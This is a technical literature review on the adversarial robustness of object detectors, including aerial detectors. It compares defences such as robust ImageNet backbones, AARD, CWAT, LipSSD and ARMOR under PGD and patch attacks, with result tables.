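Awais and colleagues also don't state the step size of their attack, and step size has mattered a great deal for another defence. AARD, a detector, had a reported AP50 of 41.5 (out of 100) under attack, but it scored 0.7 when *On the Importance of Backbone* kept the attack budget at 8/255 and reduced the step size to 2/255. In the same re-evaluation, MTD and CWAT scored about 20.

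RetinaNet's focal loss may also weaken the test, since its gradient is small for confidently detected objects. Shafahi and colleagues had a similar problem when they added five layers to a non-robust ImageNet backbone. The resulting classifier had 6.6% accuracy under PGD but zero under a Carlini–Wagner attack, whose loss does not flatten out in the same way. A better test of FROD would use a loss like Carlini–Wagner's, with more steps and several step sizes.

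A literature search found no such test of FROD, although it did not cover every paper that cites the method. *On the Importance of Backbone* re-tested MTD, CWAT and AARD. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment* (2024), a survey that ran its own experiments, re-tested MTD, CWAT, RobustDet and AIAD, and found limited robustness on COCO.

Some signs suggest that FROD's robustness is at least partly real. Perturbations computed on a Faster R-CNN left FROD-DAT with a score of 0.576, while a direct attack reduced it to 0.252. If the defence only hid its gradients, the transferred attack might well have done more damage than the direct one. The perturbations computed against FROD also contain shapes resembling people and televisions, as perturbations against adversarially trained classifiers often do. Still, 0.202 is best read as an upper limit.

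Even with that caution, the plain swap is poor evidence that robust features are useless for detection. Its score under attack rose from 0.0039 to about 0.20 when Awais and colleagues changed how much of the backbone was retrained and how its batch normalisation worked, still without training the detector on adversarial images. Fine-tuning had apparently destroyed most of the robustness that the detector could have used. They do not report how the source classifier performs under attack, so the share of its robustness that survives even in the better version is unknown.

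### The missing test on overhead images

Searches found no experiment that initializes an aerial detector with an adversarially trained scene classifier, with or without further adversarial training. A practical obstacle, according to Wang and colleagues, is that robust pretrained models may not be available, especially for object detection.

The closest work is *Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images* (March 2024), which pretrains a Transformer to fill in hidden parts of images while an attack perturbs them, then trains the network as a detector. The abstract reports better clean accuracy and robustness on three datasets, even without adversarial fine-tuning, but gives no scores or attack settings. This supports the idea that robustness from pretraining can carry over to an aerial detector through ordinary training. However, the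 pretraining uses no scene labels, so the result does not show whether a robust scene classifier would work as well.

Researchers have transferred robustness from one scene classifier to another. Rogannagari and Islam (2025), in *MTFM*, adversarially trained a ResNet-50 on EuroSAT and fine-tuned it for AID. The fine-tuned network correctly labeled 81.5% of AID images when a patch covered about 8% of the image, compared with 45.9% for a network adversarially trained on AID itself and 4.0% for an undefended one. These figures probably overstate the robustness that transferred, because Rogannagari and Islam used only a transfer attack, with patches computed on undefended AID classifiers.

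It is also unclear whether a scene classifier would be a better starting point than a robust ImageNet model. Shafahi and colleagues found that robustness transfers better between similar datasets, which favours a classifier trained on overhead scenes. But adversarial training needs a lot of data, and ImageNet is far larger than AID or EuroSAT.

Small labeled datasets may make the frozen approach more attractive for aerial detection. In a test on CIFAR-100 with few images per class, Shafahi and colleagues got better clean and robust accuracy by training a new last layer on frozen robust features than by adversarially fine-tuning the network. A detector has to learn much more than a new last layer, though, so the advantage may not carry over.

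Freezing could also affect small aircraft differently from large ones. When Torchvision retrains only one backbone block, it retrains the last, which has a stride of 32. The layers that produce the stride-8 features, which matter most for small objects, keep the classifier's weights. This preserves any robustness those features have but stops them from adapting to aircraft a few pixels wide.

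## Adversarial fine-tuning of detectors from a robust backbone

The FROD experiments mostly trained the detector on clean images, so any robustness under attack had to come from the backbone. In *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* (first posted in 2023 and published in an IEEE journal in 2025), Li, Chen and Hu start from the same kind of backbone but also train the whole detector adversarially. Their results are the strongest evidence found that a robust classifier can help a detector. However, they used an ImageNet classifier and tested on everyday photographs, so the evidence applies only indirectly to overhead scenes.

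### The recipe

Developers download a backbone that was adversarially trained on ImageNet, add a detection head and train both on perturbed images. They set the backbone's learning rate, which controls the size of each weight update, to a tenth of the head's. The backbone can then adapt to the new images without losing much of what it learned from ImageNet.

To save computation, Li, Chen and Hu use FreeAT, a method that gets two updates out of each gradient calculation. If $\eta$ is the learning rate, the updates are

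$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y), \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_\epsilon\left(\delta + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y))\right)$$

FreeAT improves the detector's weights and strengthens the perturbation four times on each batch of images, then carries the perturbation over to the next batch. It goes through the dataset a quarter as many times, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. Full adversarial training with ten PGD steps takes about ten times as much computation and gave almost the same robustness, with an AP50 under attack of 32.4, compared with 32.2 for FreeAT.

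### Smaller steps and the AARD defence

Before testing the recipe, Li, Chen and Hu re-examined earlier defences, whose developers had used PGD with a step size equal to the whole budget. This makes the search crude. If such an attack starts from the clean image with a budget of 8/255, it can only leave each pixel value unchanged or shift it by exactly 8/255, however many iterations it runs (apart from values that hit black or white). They compared four step sizes and found that a quarter of the budget did the most damage, so they chose 20 iterations of 2/255 each.

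The change was fatal to AARD, which Dong, Wei and Lin (2022), in *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector*, also call RobustDet. They had noticed that, during adversarial training of a detector, learning from clean images tends to raise the loss on perturbed ones and vice versa. AARD therefore uses different weights for the two kinds of image. A small network, the discriminator, looks at the image and outputs probabilities $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_M$, which set the mixture of $M$ stored filters in each adapted layer:

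$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \pi_i\,\theta_i$$

On VOC, AARD seemed to avoid the usual trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. Dong and colleagues reported an AP50 of 75.4 on clean images, close to the 77.5 of an ordinary SSD detector, and 41.5 under the classification attack. Because an attacker might target the discriminator, they added a loss term to push its outputs for clean and perturbed images further apart. AARD also remained robust in tests with up to 20 PGD steps.

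Li, Chen and Hu tested AARD with its released code and weights, changing only the attack's step size. AARD scored an AP50 of 0.7, below the 1.3 of their undefended SSD. They found that the discriminator recognised only large perturbations, so several small updates could get past it. The attack can then presumably work against the filters meant for clean images, which would explain why AARD did no better than an undefended detector.

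Other methods in the re-evaluation kept some robustness. MTD, which trains on perturbations that target the larger of each object's class and box losses, scored 19.6. CWAT, which balances the attack across classes so that common ones don't dominate, scored 21.0. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) still uses the original AARD scores, published by Dong and colleagues, to describe RobustDet as ahead of MTD and CWAT on both clean and attacked images. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* may make such errors easier to catch, since its tool lets researchers set the attack parameters and stores finished evaluations for comparison.

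### Results on VOC

The table shows AP50 for Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. All attacks use 20 steps and a budget of 8/255. The combined attack raises the class and box losses together, with the same class balancing as CWAT.

| Detector training | Backbone | Clean | Class attack | Box attack | Combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | ordinary | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 | 21.8 |
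| Adversarial | robust | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 | 34.4 |
| MTD | ordinary | 60.0 | 18.2 | 39.7 | 20.7 |
| MTD | robust | 70.0 | 30.8 | 51.4 | 33.2 |
| CWAT | ordinary | 58.2 | 19.1 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| CWAT | robust | 69.0 | 32.2 | 51.7 | 33.7 |

The recipe with the robust backbone adds 12 to 14 points of AP50 under the class attack and recovers about half of the clean AP50 lost to adversarial training. MTD and CWAT hardly differ from plain adversarial training on the detector's own loss. The gain is smaller on SSD, which takes images of only 300 by 300 pixels. There, the recipe with plain adversarial training raises AP50 under the class attack from 20.7 to 25.2.

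The rows with a robust backbone also use a different optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) and the lower backbone learning rate. Li, Chen and Hu varied these separately:

| Initial backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean | Class attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | SGD | full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Robust | SGD | full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 20.0 |
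| Robust | AdamW | full | 54.2 | 21.2 |
| Robust | AdamW | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| Robust | AdamW | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

With SGD, changing only the initial weights accounts for 10 of the 13.2 points, but the same change adds only 1.2 points with AdamW at the full learning rate. A developer who updates a robust backbone too fast can therefore lose nearly all its benefit, even while training the detector on adversarial images.

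When the backbone is frozen, its weights come entirely from ImageNet classification, yet the detector scores 30.0 under attack, only 2.2 points below the full recipe. So features learned for classification can supply most of the robustness if the head is trained on adversarial images. Li, Chen and Hu do not report results for the same detector with a head trained on clean images, which would show how much the head's adversarial training contributes. FROD is the closest comparison, but it used a different detector and a weaker attack.

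Li, Chen and Hu extended adversarial training on VOC to ten times the standard schedule with an ordinary backbone, but robustness levelled off far below that of the recipe. They argue that VOC is too small for adversarial training, whereas ImageNet has over a million images. If they are right, the robust backbone helps largely because it was already trained on so many perturbed images, and a classifier trained adversarially on a few thousand overhead scenes may help much less.

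### Robust AP by object size

Li, Chen and Hu then tested Faster R-CNN, FCOS and DN-DETR on COCO with a budget of 4/255. DN-DETR uses a Transformer to output a set of objects directly, and in this experiment it used features from a single grid instead of several. With robust backbones, AP50 under the class attack was 25.5 for Faster R-CNN, 25.2 for FCOS and 27.7 for DN-DETR. The same detectors scored between 17.7 and 18.6 after adversarial training with ordinary backbones.

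The next table gives strict COCO scores by object size. Small objects cover less than 32 by 32 pixels, and large ones cover more than 96 by 96. The last column is the recipe's score under the class attack divided by its clean score.

| Detector | Objects | Ordinary training, clean | Recipe, clean | Recipe, attacked | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | small | 24.3 | 15.0 | 5.6 | 37% |
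| Faster R-CNN | medium | 44.1 | 32.4 | 14.9 | 46% |
| Faster R-CNN | large | 52.6 | 40.7 | 22.2 | 55% |
| FCOS | small | 26.4 | 16.4 | 6.4 | 39% |
| FCOS | medium | 45.5 | 33.2 | 16.0 | 48% |
| FCOS | large | 54.4 | 40.8 | 22.4 | 55% |
| DN-DETR | small | 19.4 | 12.5 | 5.3 | 42% |
| DN-DETR | medium | 45.6 | 34.1 | 17.7 | 52% |
| DN-DETR | large | 62.0 | 49.6 | 26.7 | 54% |

The recipe lowers Faster R-CNN's clean AP by 38% on small objects and 23% on large ones, and the attack then removes a larger share of the remaining AP on small objects than on large ones. Under attack, the resulting detector retains 23% of the ordinary detector's clean AP on small objects and 42% on large ones.

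Li, Chen and Hu conclude that robustness at each object size depends on clean accuracy at that size. This fits the ranking, since every detector does worst on small objects and best on large ones, with or without an attack. But it doesn't explain why Faster R-CNN loses a larger share of its clean score on small objects than on large ones. If it kept 55% of its clean score on small objects, as it does on large ones, it would score about 8.2 on them under attack instead of 5.6.

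A looser version of their claim could still hold, because objects that are hard to detect probably get lower confidence scores, so a smaller perturbation would be enough to hide them. Lower clean AP would then go with a smaller share of that AP kept under attack. Across detectors, though, DN-DETR has the lowest clean AP on small objects and keeps the largest share of it. A fairer test of whether size matters beyond difficulty would compare small and large objects that the detector finds with equal confidence on clean images.

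They also suggest that designs meant to help with small objects, such as features at several scales, stop working properly under attack. The results on small objects give this some support. Faster R-CNN's lead over the single-grid DN-DETR falls from 2.5 points on clean images to 0.3 under attack, and FCOS's lead falls from 3.9 points to 1.1.

By contrast, the attack on the box loss affects small and large objects almost equally in two detectors. Faster R-CNN keeps 65% of its clean AP on small objects and 68% on large ones, and FCOS keeps 85% and 89%. For these two, the disadvantage of small objects comes mainly from attacks on the class scores rather than from misplaced boxes, even though an error of a few pixels matters more for a small box. DN-DETR is an exception, keeping 66% on small objects and 84% on large ones.

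Undefended detectors show a similar pattern under transfer attacks. Nguyen and colleagues computed perturbations of up to 10/255 on a small group of detectors and tested the perturbed images on 26 models. When they computed the perturbations on Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, a Faster R-CNN with a deeper backbone, ResNet-101, lost 27% of its AP on small objects, 17% on medium ones and 14% on large ones. The larger version of Grounding DINO, a recent detector pretrained on images and text, lost 12% on small objects and 1.5% on large ones. YOLOv3 itself lost slightly less on small objects (21%) than on large ones (22%).

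Part of the 27% drop for small objects may come from sensitivity to noise of any kind. Random noise of the same maximum size lowered the ResNet-101 detector's overall AP50 by 5%, but Nguyen and colleagues did not break that figure down by object size. A random-noise baseline for small objects alone would show how much of the 27% comes from the attack's design.

### What a more robust classifier buys

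If classifier robustness transfers to detection, a more robust classifier should make a more robust detector. Li, Chen and Hu replaced ResNet-50 with ConvNeXt-T, a newer network of similar size. ConvNeXt-T has 48.8% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50. The table gives strict AP on COCO, with the ResNet-50 result before each arrow.

| Detector | Objects | Clean | Class attack | Share kept |
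|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | small | 15.0 → 19.3 | 5.6 → 7.4 | 37% → 38% |
| Faster R-CNN | large | 40.7 → 46.8 | 22.2 → 28.7 | 55% → 61% |
| FCOS | small | 16.4 → 20.1 | 6.4 → 8.6 | 39% → 43% |
| FCOS | large | 40.8 → 48.1 | 22.4 → 29.0 | 55% → 60% |
| DN-DETR | small | 12.5 → 13.4 | 5.3 → 7.1 | 42% → 53% |
| DN-DETR | large | 49.6 → 54.7 | 26.7 → 32.8 | 54% → 60% |

In Faster R-CNN, a 12.4-point gain in the classifier's robust accuracy adds 6.5 points of AP under attack for large objects and 1.8 points for small ones. The relative gain is slightly higher for small objects, at 32% compared with 29%. The difference in points is mostly due to the detector's low initial AP on small objects.

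For Faster R-CNN, the improvement on small objects also looks more like better general detection than added robustness. Clean AP on small objects rose by 29%, almost as much as AP under attack. On large objects, clean AP rose by only 15%, so about half of the proportional gain under attack came from retaining a larger share of clean AP. For DN-DETR, by contrast, clean AP on small objects barely changed while AP under attack rose by a third.

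Because ConvNeXt-T differs from ResNet-50 in much more than robustness, a second comparison uses two versions of ConvNeXt-T from different adversarial training methods, with 44.4% and 48.8% accuracy under AutoAttack. The more robust version raised Faster R-CNN's AP under attack from 6.1 to 7.4 on small objects and from 27.2 to 28.7 on large ones. In FCOS, AP under attack rose by 1.4 points on small objects and 1.1 on large ones. Better adversarial pretraining can therefore help small objects about as much as large ones, though both detectors also became better at finding small objects in clean images.

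Li, Chen and Hu concluded that the backbone matters more for robustness than the detection head. They tested this by shifting computation from the heads to the backbone, adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and making the heads narrower or shallower. All three detectors improved by about one point of AP50 under the class attack and ran at least as fast as before. FCOS gained the most, from 31.7 to 33.3. Its AP on small objects under attack rose from 8.6 to 9.0, the best in the study, but the ordinary FCOS reaches 26.4 on small objects in clean images.

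They suspect that early layers matter because later ones amplify any disturbance. As a preliminary test, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into two parts with roughly equal numbers of weights and trained one part adversarially while freezing the other. Training the earlier part gave 38.6% accuracy under PGD, and training the later part gave 9.9%. But more than half of a ResNet-50's weights are in the last of its four stages, so the earlier part must include at least the first three. The result therefore supports making most of the backbone robust, but provides little evidence about whether the first few layers are enough.

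### Misses and background errors

Li, Chen and Hu used COCO's analysis tool to find out how the attacks cause errors. The tool draws the precision–recall curve under a strict IoU threshold, then redraws it with a looser one. It then cumulatively excludes poorly placed boxes, confusion with similar classes, confusion with other classes and false alarms on the background, redrawing the curve each time. The area gained at each step shows how much that kind of error lowers average precision. Any area still missing at the end is due to objects that the detector never found.

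The attack mainly made all three detectors miss more objects and raise more false alarms on the background. Confusion between classes, the only error a scene classifier can make, increased less.

However, this analysis covers only the attack on the class loss, an attack that directly promotes these failures. A breakdown under the box attack would probably show more misplaced boxes. The tool's order also affects the result, because a box that an attack moves far enough off its object can count as both a background error and a miss.

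### Attacks that transfer between detectors

Li, Chen and Hu also computed perturbations on each of six robust detectors, three with ResNet-50 and three with ConvNeXt-T, and tested them on the others. A shared backbone helped the attacker more than a shared head. For example, Faster R-CNN with ConvNeXt-T has an AP50 of 55.4 on clean images and 32.4 under a direct attack. Perturbations from FCOS with the same backbone lowered it to 36.3, while those from the three ResNet-50 detectors, including another Faster R-CNN, left it between 41.0 and 42.6.

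The likely reason is that detectors with the same backbone here also start from the same ImageNet weights, and the low learning rate keeps them close to those weights. If a perturbation shifts the features $g(x)$ in one detector, it will shift them in a similar way in the other, so both heads receive damaged input. Detectors with different backbones have less in common for an attack to exploit.

The effect is not always large. DN-DETR with ResNet-50 has a clean AP50 of 49.1, which fell to about 34 under perturbations from the other two ResNet-50 detectors and to 35–36 under perturbations from ConvNeXt-T detectors.

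Nguyen and colleagues found an even less regular pattern among undefended detectors. RetinaNet lost 19% of its mAP to perturbations from a Faster R-CNN with the same ResNet-50 backbone, and 10% and 7% to those from two YOLOv3 models with other backbones. But FCOS, also with ResNet-50, lost between 6% and 7% in all three cases. This may be because ordinary fine-tuning had moved the backbones further apart than the recipe does. The detector's head can also affect transfer. *Corrupting Attention* (2026) cites an analysis in which attacks transferred readily between relatives of DETR, the Transformer detector from which DN-DETR descends, but much less to convolutional detectors such as Faster R-CNN.

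If the backbone is public, attackers can get the same weights. They could add any detection head and compute perturbations without seeing the finished detector. Against the robust detectors above, such an attack would still be weaker than one computed on the detector itself.

### The recipe against patches

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested the recipe against a threat it was not designed for. It attacked person detectors in digital images, using a patch and two clothing patterns: a repeating texture (AdvTexture) and a camouflage print (AdvCaT). The table gives AP50 for Faster R-CNN under attacks adapted to each defence.

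| Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| MTD, ordinary backbone | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Recipe of Li, Chen and Hu | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

PBCAT uses the same robust backbone and adds patches to the training images. It picks a random square inside an object's box, divides it into 64 pieces and perturbs the half with the largest gradients by up to 64/255. It also perturbs the whole image by up to 4/255. In a simpler version with an undivided square patch, adding the whole-image perturbation to training raised AP50 under the patch attack from 35.4 to 72.8.

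The original recipe did well here for Faster R-CNN, but not consistently for other detectors. With FCOS, AP50 under the patch attack was 29.9, compared with 53.9 without any defence. With DN-DETR, the recipe scored 0.0 and 0.1 against the two clothing patterns. The recipe's robustness to pixel perturbations is therefore a poor predictor of a detector's robustness to patches, even when the backbone is the same.

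Li and colleagues left out YOLO detectors because YOLO backbones are custom designs and no adversarially pretrained versions exist. Developers who want a robust YOLO would have to do the adversarial ImageNet pretraining themselves.

### Robustness without a pretrained backbone

Lébé and colleagues take a different route with LipSSD, which gets its robustness from the design of its layers. Everywhere except in the part that predicts boxes, they constrain each layer so that it cannot enlarge a difference between two inputs, although one pooling layer can still do so by a fixed factor. If $g$ is the constrained part of the network,

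$$\|g(x+\delta)-g(x)\|_2 \le K\,\|\delta\|_2$$

where $K$ is the product of the layers' individual limits. Standard pretrained weights do not satisfy these constraints, so LipSSD has to start from scratch. On VOC this is costly, with a clean AP50 of 56.6 against 78.7 for an ordinary SSD.

Two other datasets give some indication of how well the method works on small objects. KITTI contains street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians of various sizes. LARD contains simulated views from aircraft on approach, usually with one very small runway. The table shows AP50 before and after the class attack, with the perturbation's $\ell_2$ norm limited to 1.

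| Detector | KITTI | LARD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SSD | 79.8 → 22.9 | 95.1 → 2.6 |
| LipSSD | 76.8 → 65.3 | 94.8 → 22.4 |
| Ordinary FCOS | 78.7 → 35.1 | 96.5 → 16.0 |
| LipFCOS | 74.7 → 69.0 | 88.8 → 67.1 |

LipSSD keeps 85% of its clean score on KITTI but only 24% on LARD. Some of that gap may come from how the norm limits the attack. An attacker who puts the whole budget on one 32 by 32 pixel object can change each colour value by 4.6/255, but only by 0.7/255 on a 200 by 200 pixel object. A per-value limit such as 4/255 would not give the attacker this advantage on small objects.

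LipFCOS applies the same constraints to FCOS and keeps 76% on LARD, about three times LipSSD's share, although both use the same type of backbone. LipFCOS predicts from a feature pyramid, from which Lébé and colleagues removed the two coarsest grids for LARD. Under the box attack, its AP50 on LARD falls to 37.4, compared with 20.3 for LipSSD. So for small runways, the parts of the detector after the backbone made a large difference to robustness, whereas Li, Chen and Hu found little difference between three kinds of head on COCO as a whole.

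## Robust training of detectors on aerial images

In *Demotivate Adversarial Defense in Remote Sensing*, an early defence study on overhead images, Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021) considered attacks no real threat to most mapping work, which is neither urgent nor safety-critical. They mainly wanted to know whether a defence would also make networks overfit less and cope better with unfamiliar places. To find out, they trained and attacked detectors on three aerial datasets with targets of different sizes.

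### A gradient penalty on the backbone

The detectors were SSDs with a VGG or ResNet backbone, working on greyscale images. Adversarial training would have taken too much computation, so Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss instead:

$$\left\|\,\nabla_x \|f(x)-\hat f\|_2^2\,\right\|_1$$

Here $f(x)$ is the last feature map of the backbone and $\hat f$ is its average over the batch. The inner part measures how far an image's features are from that average. The gradient gives the rate at which this distance changes with each pixel value, and the outer norm sums the absolute values of these rates. If each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the distance can change by at most about $\epsilon$ times this sum, so the penalty suits the usual per-pixel limit on attacks. However, it doesn't prevent the features from moving a long way while staying the same distance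 from the average.

The penalty uses no boxes or labels, so a developer could add it unchanged to a scene classifier. The parts specific to detection are in the attack and the scoring. The attack is FGSM with a budget of 2/255, and it averages the loss over all the targets in the image.

Scores are G-scores, the geometric mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$:

$$G = \sqrt{P\,R}$$

A detector with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.4 has a G-score of 0.6, or 60 on the scale used below. Unlike AP, the G-score measures performance at a single confidence threshold, so the two aren't comparable.

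A detection counts as correct if its centre lies within 1.5 metres of the target's centre. For a car whose box is 4.5 metres square, a predicted box of the right size that is 1.5 metres too far to one side has an IoU of 0.5, so the rule is about as strict on position as AP50. But the rule does not depend on box size. A box centred on the car but twice as wide and twice as high has an IoU of only 0.25 and still counts as correct. Localisation is therefore easier than under AP50, and an attack that only distorted box sizes would not lower the score.

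### Results for targets of 32, 48 and 64 pixels

In the table, the number before each arrow is the G-score on clean images, and the number after it is the score under FGSM. "Extra data" means ordinary training with additional images from other datasets.

| Detector | VEDAI, 32 px | DFC, 48 px | ISPRS, 64 px |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ordinary | 53 → 30 | 66 → 51 | 78 → 66 |
| VGG, penalty | 53 → 36 | 65 → 57 | 80 → 74 |
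| VGG, extra data | 62 → 31 | 71 → 49 | 85 → 64 |
| ResNet, ordinary | 39 → 22 | 60 → 24 | 80 → 50 |
| ResNet, penalty | 43 → 20 | 49 → 29 | 81 → 69 |
| ResNet, extra data | 57 → 21 | 65 → 26 | 82 → 52 |

With VGG, the penalty raised the score under attack by 6 to 8 points on every dataset and barely changed the score on clean images. With ResNet, it raised the score under attack by 19 points for 64-pixel targets and 5 points for 48-pixel targets, but lowered it by 2 points for the smallest targets. Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues write that the defence has no effect on clean data. This is true on average, but ResNet's clean score fell by 11 points on DFC.

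Under attack, the detectors with the penalty kept 47% to 68% of their clean score on 32-pixel targets and 85% to 93% on 64-pixel ones. This difference may not be due to size alone, because the 32-pixel targets come from VEDAI and the 64-pixel ones from ISPRS, and the two datasets also differ in location and resolution. Even without an attack, the ordinary VGG detector scores 25 points lower on VEDAI than on ISPRS, and the ordinary ResNet detector scores 41 points lower. Retraining on ISPRS images shrunk to half their width and height would separate the effect of size from that of the dataset, because the targets would be 32 pixels but come from the same places.

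The attack is also mild, as the ordinary VGG detector keeps 85% of its clean score on the 64-pixel targets without any defence. There are no results for PGD, which matters more than usual because the penalty makes the loss landscape flatter at the clean image but could leave it steep a short distance away.

### Robustness to new places

To study unfamiliar places, Chan-Hon-Tong and colleagues switched from detection to segmenting buildings, because detectors performed extremely badly on a dataset other than the one they were trained on. They trained networks on AIRS, a dataset of roofs, and tested them on AIRS and on ISPRS images of Vaihingen. This time they used adversarial training with FGSM as the defence. The scores are pixel-level IoU in percent.

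| Training | AIRS, clean → attacked | Vaihingen, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74 → 63 | 58 → 44 |
| Adversarial | 72 → 68 | 62 → 54 |
| Ordinary, with extra data | 85 → 77 | 80 → 69 |

They conclude that robustness to attack and robustness to new places are uncorrelated. The adversarially trained network did 4 points better than the ordinary one in Vaihingen, so "no improvement" is slightly too strong. But extra data raised the score there by 22 points to 80, matching a network trained on ISPRS itself. If a model only needs to work in new places, more varied images are a better use of effort.

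They also conclude that extra data does not protect against attacks, since the score still drops by about 10 points. Yet the network with extra data scores highest under attack on both datasets, 9 points above the adversarially trained network on AIRS and 15 points above it on Vaihingen. For the detectors, adding extra data hardly changes the scores under attack. It is unclear why the two tasks differ, because the defences differed as well and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the task.

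### Balancing the attack across objects and classes

In 2025, Ci and colleagues trained detectors with perturbations that raise a loss covering classes, boxes and confidence. Their method also uses a class-aware weighting, which is meant to keep common classes from getting all the protection. They tested it on VOC and on DIOR, whose 20 classes range from vehicles and ships to stadiums and airports.

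The abstract gives no formula for the weighting. The idea has a well-documented precedent in CWAT, the method that Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, developed for everyday photographs. Their attack maximises

$$L = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{j=1}^{n_c}\Big[\min(l_{cls,j},\,\beta)+\min(l_{box,j},\,\beta)\Big]$$

where $C$ is the number of classes present in the image and $n_c$ is the number of candidate boxes matched to objects of class $c$. The cap $\beta$ is 6. Once the detector gives an object's true class a probability below about 0.25%, its class loss reaches the cap and its gradient becomes zero, so the attack stops spending effort on an object it has already hidden.

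If an image shows 45 vehicles and 5 aircraft with one matched box each, an ordinary average gives the vehicles 90% of the weight in the loss, while the formula gives each class half. A single aircraft therefore counts nine times as much as a single vehicle. These weights apply only when computing the perturbation, and the detector then trains on the perturbed image with its ordinary loss. For a scene classifier, which has one label per image and no boxes, the expression reduces to a capped cross-entropy.

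The class weights affect the attack less than one would expect from the formula, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. If a pixel affects objects of only one class, its value changes in the same direction whatever that class's weight is. The weights matter only at pixels where the gradients from two classes have opposite signs, which requires the receptive fields for objects of those classes to overlap.

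Chen and colleagues measured the effect of class weighting by comparing CWAT with a version that keeps the caps but drops the weighting. The table shows AP50 for SSD, with ten-step PGD at 8/255.

| Dataset | Version | Clean | Class attack | Box attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | without class weighting | 0.518 | 0.229 | 0.372 |
| VOC | with class weighting | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.367 |
| COCO | without class weighting | 0.211 | 0.100 | 0.140 |
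| COCO | with class weighting | 0.237 | 0.142 | 0.155 |

All of these COCO scores, clean and attacked, use an IoU of 0.5, so FROD-DAT's lead over CWAT on COCO holds for both kinds of image. On VOC the weighting changed almost nothing. Chen and colleagues explain that most VOC images contain fewer classes than COCO images, which leaves little to balance. The weighting also did not even out AP across the VOC classes. Under an attack that itself balances the classes, AP ranged from 0.033 for cows to 0.435 for cars with the weighting, and from 0.058 to 0.425 without it.

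For aerial images, the benefit of the weighting should therefore depend on how many classes share an image. The weighting could also help or hurt small objects. One ship beside many storage tanks gains weight, but forty cars beside a single stadium drop from nearly all of the loss to half. Comparing AP under attack for each DIOR class, with and without the weighting, would show which effect is larger.

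Ci and colleagues report substantial gains in mAP under PGD, high accuracy on clean images, and better resistance to white-box and black-box attacks. The abstract gives no mAP figures for DIOR, clean or attacked, and doesn't state the attack budget or step size, so it is hard to say how much robustness the method adds. AARD also looked strong under PGD until Li, Chen and Hu reduced the step size, and in their tests CWAT did no better than plain adversarial training. The most informative test would be a comparison with plain adversarial training on DIOR under PGD with many small steps.

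*Structured Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust Object Detection in Remote Sensing Images* moves the adversarial part of training into pretraining because, according to its abstract, sophisticated adversarial training of aerial detectors tends to make them more robust but less accurate.

### Training against patches with 780 images

Developers of aerial detectors often have few labelled images from the place where they will use the detector. Each new camera has its own height, angle and light, and someone has to draw the bounding boxes by hand. Wang and colleagues designed ARMOR, posted in August 2026, for this situation. They take a YOLOv3 detector trained to find cars in a larger aerial dataset and fine-tune it on the 780 street images.

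Wang and colleagues use ten copies of each image with simulated weather such as rain, snow or fog, in addition to the masked backgrounds and random patches described earlier. They redraw the patches every epoch but never compute an attack during training, so ARMOR is a form of data augmentation rather than adversarial training. It needs bounding boxes to separate the car from the background and to determine where the patch goes. Scene labels don't provide this information, and the background is much of what a scene classifier has to recognise.

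Wang and colleagues tried adversarial fine-tuning, but it was highly unstable and gave bad results in every setting. This fits Li, Chen and Hu's argument that even VOC is too small for adversarial training. Their remedy is to use a backbone made robust on ImageNet, but none was readily available for YOLOv3.

The attacker prints one patch and puts it on the car's roof. In the transfer attack, the attacker computes the patch on the original car detector, before fine-tuning. In the defence-aware attack, the attacker also has the fine-tuned weights and knows the defence. The table compares the detector's mean confidence on the cars after ARMOR and after ordinary fine-tuning plus simulated weather. Detectors commonly use a confidence cut-off of 0.5 for reporting a car.

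| Test | Ordinary fine-tuning | ARMOR |
|---|---|---|
| Street camera, no patch | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Street camera, transfer attack | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Street camera, defence-aware attack | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Street camera, printed transfer patch | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| Drone over a car park, no patch | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Drone over a car park, transfer attack | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Drone over a car park, defence-aware attack | 0.43 | 0.71 |
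| Moving toy cars, no patch | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Moving toy cars, printed transfer patch | 0.23 | 0.59 |

For the drone tests, Wang and colleagues trained new models on the drone footage, a dataset of only 541 images. In the tests with toy cars, which stand in for fast traffic, motion blur lowers ARMOR's confidence on unpatched cars far more than it lowers the baseline's. Wang and colleagues suspect that ARMOR relies more on the appearance of the car itself, which blur changes.

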